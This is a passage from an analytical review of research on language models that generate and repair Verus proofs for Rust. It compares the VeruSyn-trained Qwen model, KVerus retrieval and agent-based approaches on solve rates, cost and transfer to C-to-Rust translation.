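The model kept nearly all of its ability to solve these tasks, but it needs far more attempts. A team that works on both kinds of program could keep both versions and choose one for each task. Mixing short programs into the second stage might also reduce the loss, although Di and colleagues did not try this.

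### Transfer to C-to-Rust translation

Learning to respond to Verus's error messages might also help a model respond to a compiler or a failed test. Zhao and colleagues used VeruSyn's data for this reason in their C-to-Rust study. They trained Qwen3.5-27B first on general Rust code, then on VeruSyn's data, and finally on pairs of C and Rust programs that do the same thing.

In testing, the model had up to six attempts to translate each of 200 C programs. A translation counted as correct if it compiled and gave the same output as the C program on a set of tests. The success rate rose from 72.3% for the original model to 87.3% after all three stages.

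This result does not isolate the effect of the Verus data. Zhao and colleagues did not test a version without the second stage, and they list that test as future work. The third stage trained the model on the benchmark's own task, so it could explain most or all of the gain. The proposed explanation is also less direct because only about one in six of VeruSyn's generated examples is a repair example. The rest show the model how to write a proof that works the first time.

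About 120 of the 200 test programs come from CodeNet, as do most of SAFE's functions. The model that wrote VeruSyn's programs was trained on SAFE's data, so some of the second-stage programs may resemble the test programs. This could raise the score even if no repair skills transferred.

The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub, fell slightly, from 72.4% to 70.6%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to narrow training, but again the loss could come from any of the stages. Repeating the training without the Verus stage and testing on both benchmarks would show whether that stage was responsible.

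### What the cost comparison measures

The main argument for VeruSyn's trained model is its low cost. Di and colleagues calculated each model's cost on systems code from the number of tokens it used and its public price. The last column below is the cost per task divided by the share of tasks solved.

| Model and method | Solved | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen, 100 attempts | 39% | $0.17 | $0.44 |
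| Trained Qwen, with repair | 49% | $0.61 | $1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 100 attempts | 46% | $8.04 | $17.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with repair | 54% | $39.24 | $72.67 |
| o4-mini, with repair | 24% | $16.93 | $70.54 |

The trained model with repair had a slightly higher solve rate than Sonnet without repair, at about 1/13 of the cost. When Sonnet also used repair, the trained model's solve rate was five percentage points lower, at about 1/64 of the cost.

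The comparison makes Sonnet look more expensive than it would be in normal use. A task that Sonnet cannot solve uses up all 600 attempts, and tasks with long files cost the most. On the Anvil controller, Sonnet cost $104.33 per task and solved 6%. Repair raised its overall score by eight points, or about 45 tasks, at roughly $390 per additional task solved. Few teams would pay for hundreds of blind attempts from an expensive model when the same model can run as an agent, reading the errors and deciding what to do next.

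The cost estimate for the trained model may also be too low. Di and colleagues used the public token price for the ordinary Qwen model, but a team would have to host its own fine-tuned version. They report that evaluation took about 50 hours on 32 H200 GPUs, mostly because of repair on systems code. If that time covers one evaluation of the final model, the evaluation used 1,600 GPU-hours. This would cost $3,200 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, or nearly $6 for each of the 560 tasks. The trained model would still be cheaper than Sonnet with repair, but by a factor of about seven instead of 64. The GPUs may have been idle much of the time while Verus ran, so a better setup could cost less.

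### General models with tools and project knowledge

General models do much better on systems code when they work as agents. In the VeruSAGE study, Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94% of all 849 tasks as an agent, at $13.65 per task. That is about 22 times the token cost of the trained Qwen model with repair, which proved about half of the tasks. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60% of the agent runs that produced VeruSyn's logs, which covered three systems, but solved only 26% of the tasks from the other six systems with a single direct attempt. This suggests that tools help, but the projects differ, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

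KVerus improves a general model's proofs without training the model. It maps which definitions a function depends on and collects lemmas from the project and from Verus's libraries. If a lemma has no comment, the model writes a short description so KVerus can search for lemmas by meaning. The model then writes a proof and can try to repair it up to ten times. For each repair, KVerus looks up the part of the Verus documentation relevant to the error.

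With Claude Sonnet 4.0, KVerus solved 183 of 359 tasks from larger projects (51.0%). The same model with verifier feedback but no retrieved knowledge solved 16 (4.5%). These scores count a task as solved if any of three runs solved it. Liu and colleagues then removed one kind of knowledge at a time:

| Project | Tasks | Full KVerus | Without dependencies | Without lemmas | Without Verus documentation |
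|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathSpec-Bench (mathematics translated from Lean) | 104 | 81 | 42 | 63 | 75 |
| Memory allocator | 89 | 50 | 50 | 51 | 2 |
| CortenMM (memory management) | 166 | 52 | 10 | 7 | 22 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the method works on larger projects because of project knowledge and lemmas. The results on CortenMM and MathSpec-Bench fit this conclusion, but on the memory allocator only the Verus documentation made a difference. General models may fail on some systems tasks simply because they write outdated Verus.

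Both papers also use 89 tasks from the memory allocator, so KVerus can be roughly compared with the trained Qwen model. KVerus solved 56%, while the trained model solved 54% with 100 attempts and 64% with repair. KVerus used about 19,000 tokens per task. At the Sonnet 4.5 prices that Di and colleagues list, this would cost between $0.06 and $0.28, or up to three times as much if the count covers only one of the three runs. The trained model cost $0.12 without repair and $0.27 with it. The tasks may not be set up identically, but retrieval seems to remove most of the trained model's price advantage on this project.

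KVerus has also produced proofs for CortenMM, which is part of the Asterinas operating-system kernel. The proofs cover 23 previously unverified functions and total 1,387 lines, or 21% of the module's proof code. The Asterinas developers reviewed and accepted them, but people still had to correct some specifications and tidy some proofs.

Some of the newest results are for concurrent programs (Ribeiro et al., 2026). The VerusWeave tasks involve operations that a processor completes without interference from other threads, and models of how threads may change shared data. Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna solved 75–85% of the focused repair tasks, but succeeded only 29–47% of the time when they had to restore all the selected proofs in a module within 20 minutes.

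All four agents failed seven of the 75 focused tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then solved five of these, bringing the combined total to 73. The four agents also all failed seven of the 17 modules, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved only one of those, leaving six unsolved. Coordinating many proofs is therefore still hard for these agents. Using more tokens did not lead to more successful repairs, and the agent program with the lowest average cost was also among the most successful.

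The largest test of verified code generation is the vericoding benchmark from 2025. Bursuc and colleagues report that general models without special training solved 44% of its Verus tasks, 82% of its Dafny tasks and 27% of its Lean tasks. These results are more than a year old, and some of the tasks have faulty specifications.

### Whether to train a small model now

A small trained model makes the most sense for a team that has thousands of similar proof tasks or cannot send its code to an outside company. The training data are public, and the scaling results suggest that a team interested in systems code needs very little of the data. Training on all the generated programs took about 48 hours on 32 GPUs. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, 0.5% of the programs would take about 15 minutes and the logs another two hours. The total would be about 72 GPU-hours for a model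 that solves 35–40% of the systems tasks within 100 attempts.

The figure excludes the cost of making the data. A team with a different verification language would have to generate its own programs and pay for a strong agent to produce the logs. That agent must already be able to prove many of the tasks, so the team should first check whether it could use the agent directly. Training a small model pays off only if the model later handles enough tasks to recover the cost.

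Verus changes often, which is another argument against training. CortenMM's developers had to adapt their verification code to new versions of Verus eight times in six months. KVerus can look up new documentation, and it solved nearly as many small tasks with the August 2025 release (251) as with the March release (254). A trained model has the old syntax in its weights. Its developers can put corrections in the prompt, but they may eventually have to update the data and train again.

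A smaller trained component might avoid some of these drawbacks, but the evidence so far is modest. Jiang and colleagues trained a model only to choose which type of error a general model should repair next. They tested it by replaying its choices on 1,270 stored sets of repair attempts, and the number of verified programs rose from 185 to 194. Only 15 of the sets contained a success that the usual order of repairs had missed, so perfect choices would have reached just 200. The general model's ability to make repairs limited the results much more than the order of repairs did.

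Because Verus checks every proof, a team can also run a small model first and give an agent only the tasks that remain unsolved. If the trained Qwen model tried every systems task at $0.61 each and an agent took the remaining 51% at $13.65 each, the average cost would be about $7.60 per task, a little over half the cost of using the agent for everything. The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because the remaining tasks are harder than average and take the agent longer. If hosting the Qwen model cost nearly $6 per task instead of $0.61, most of the saving would disappear.
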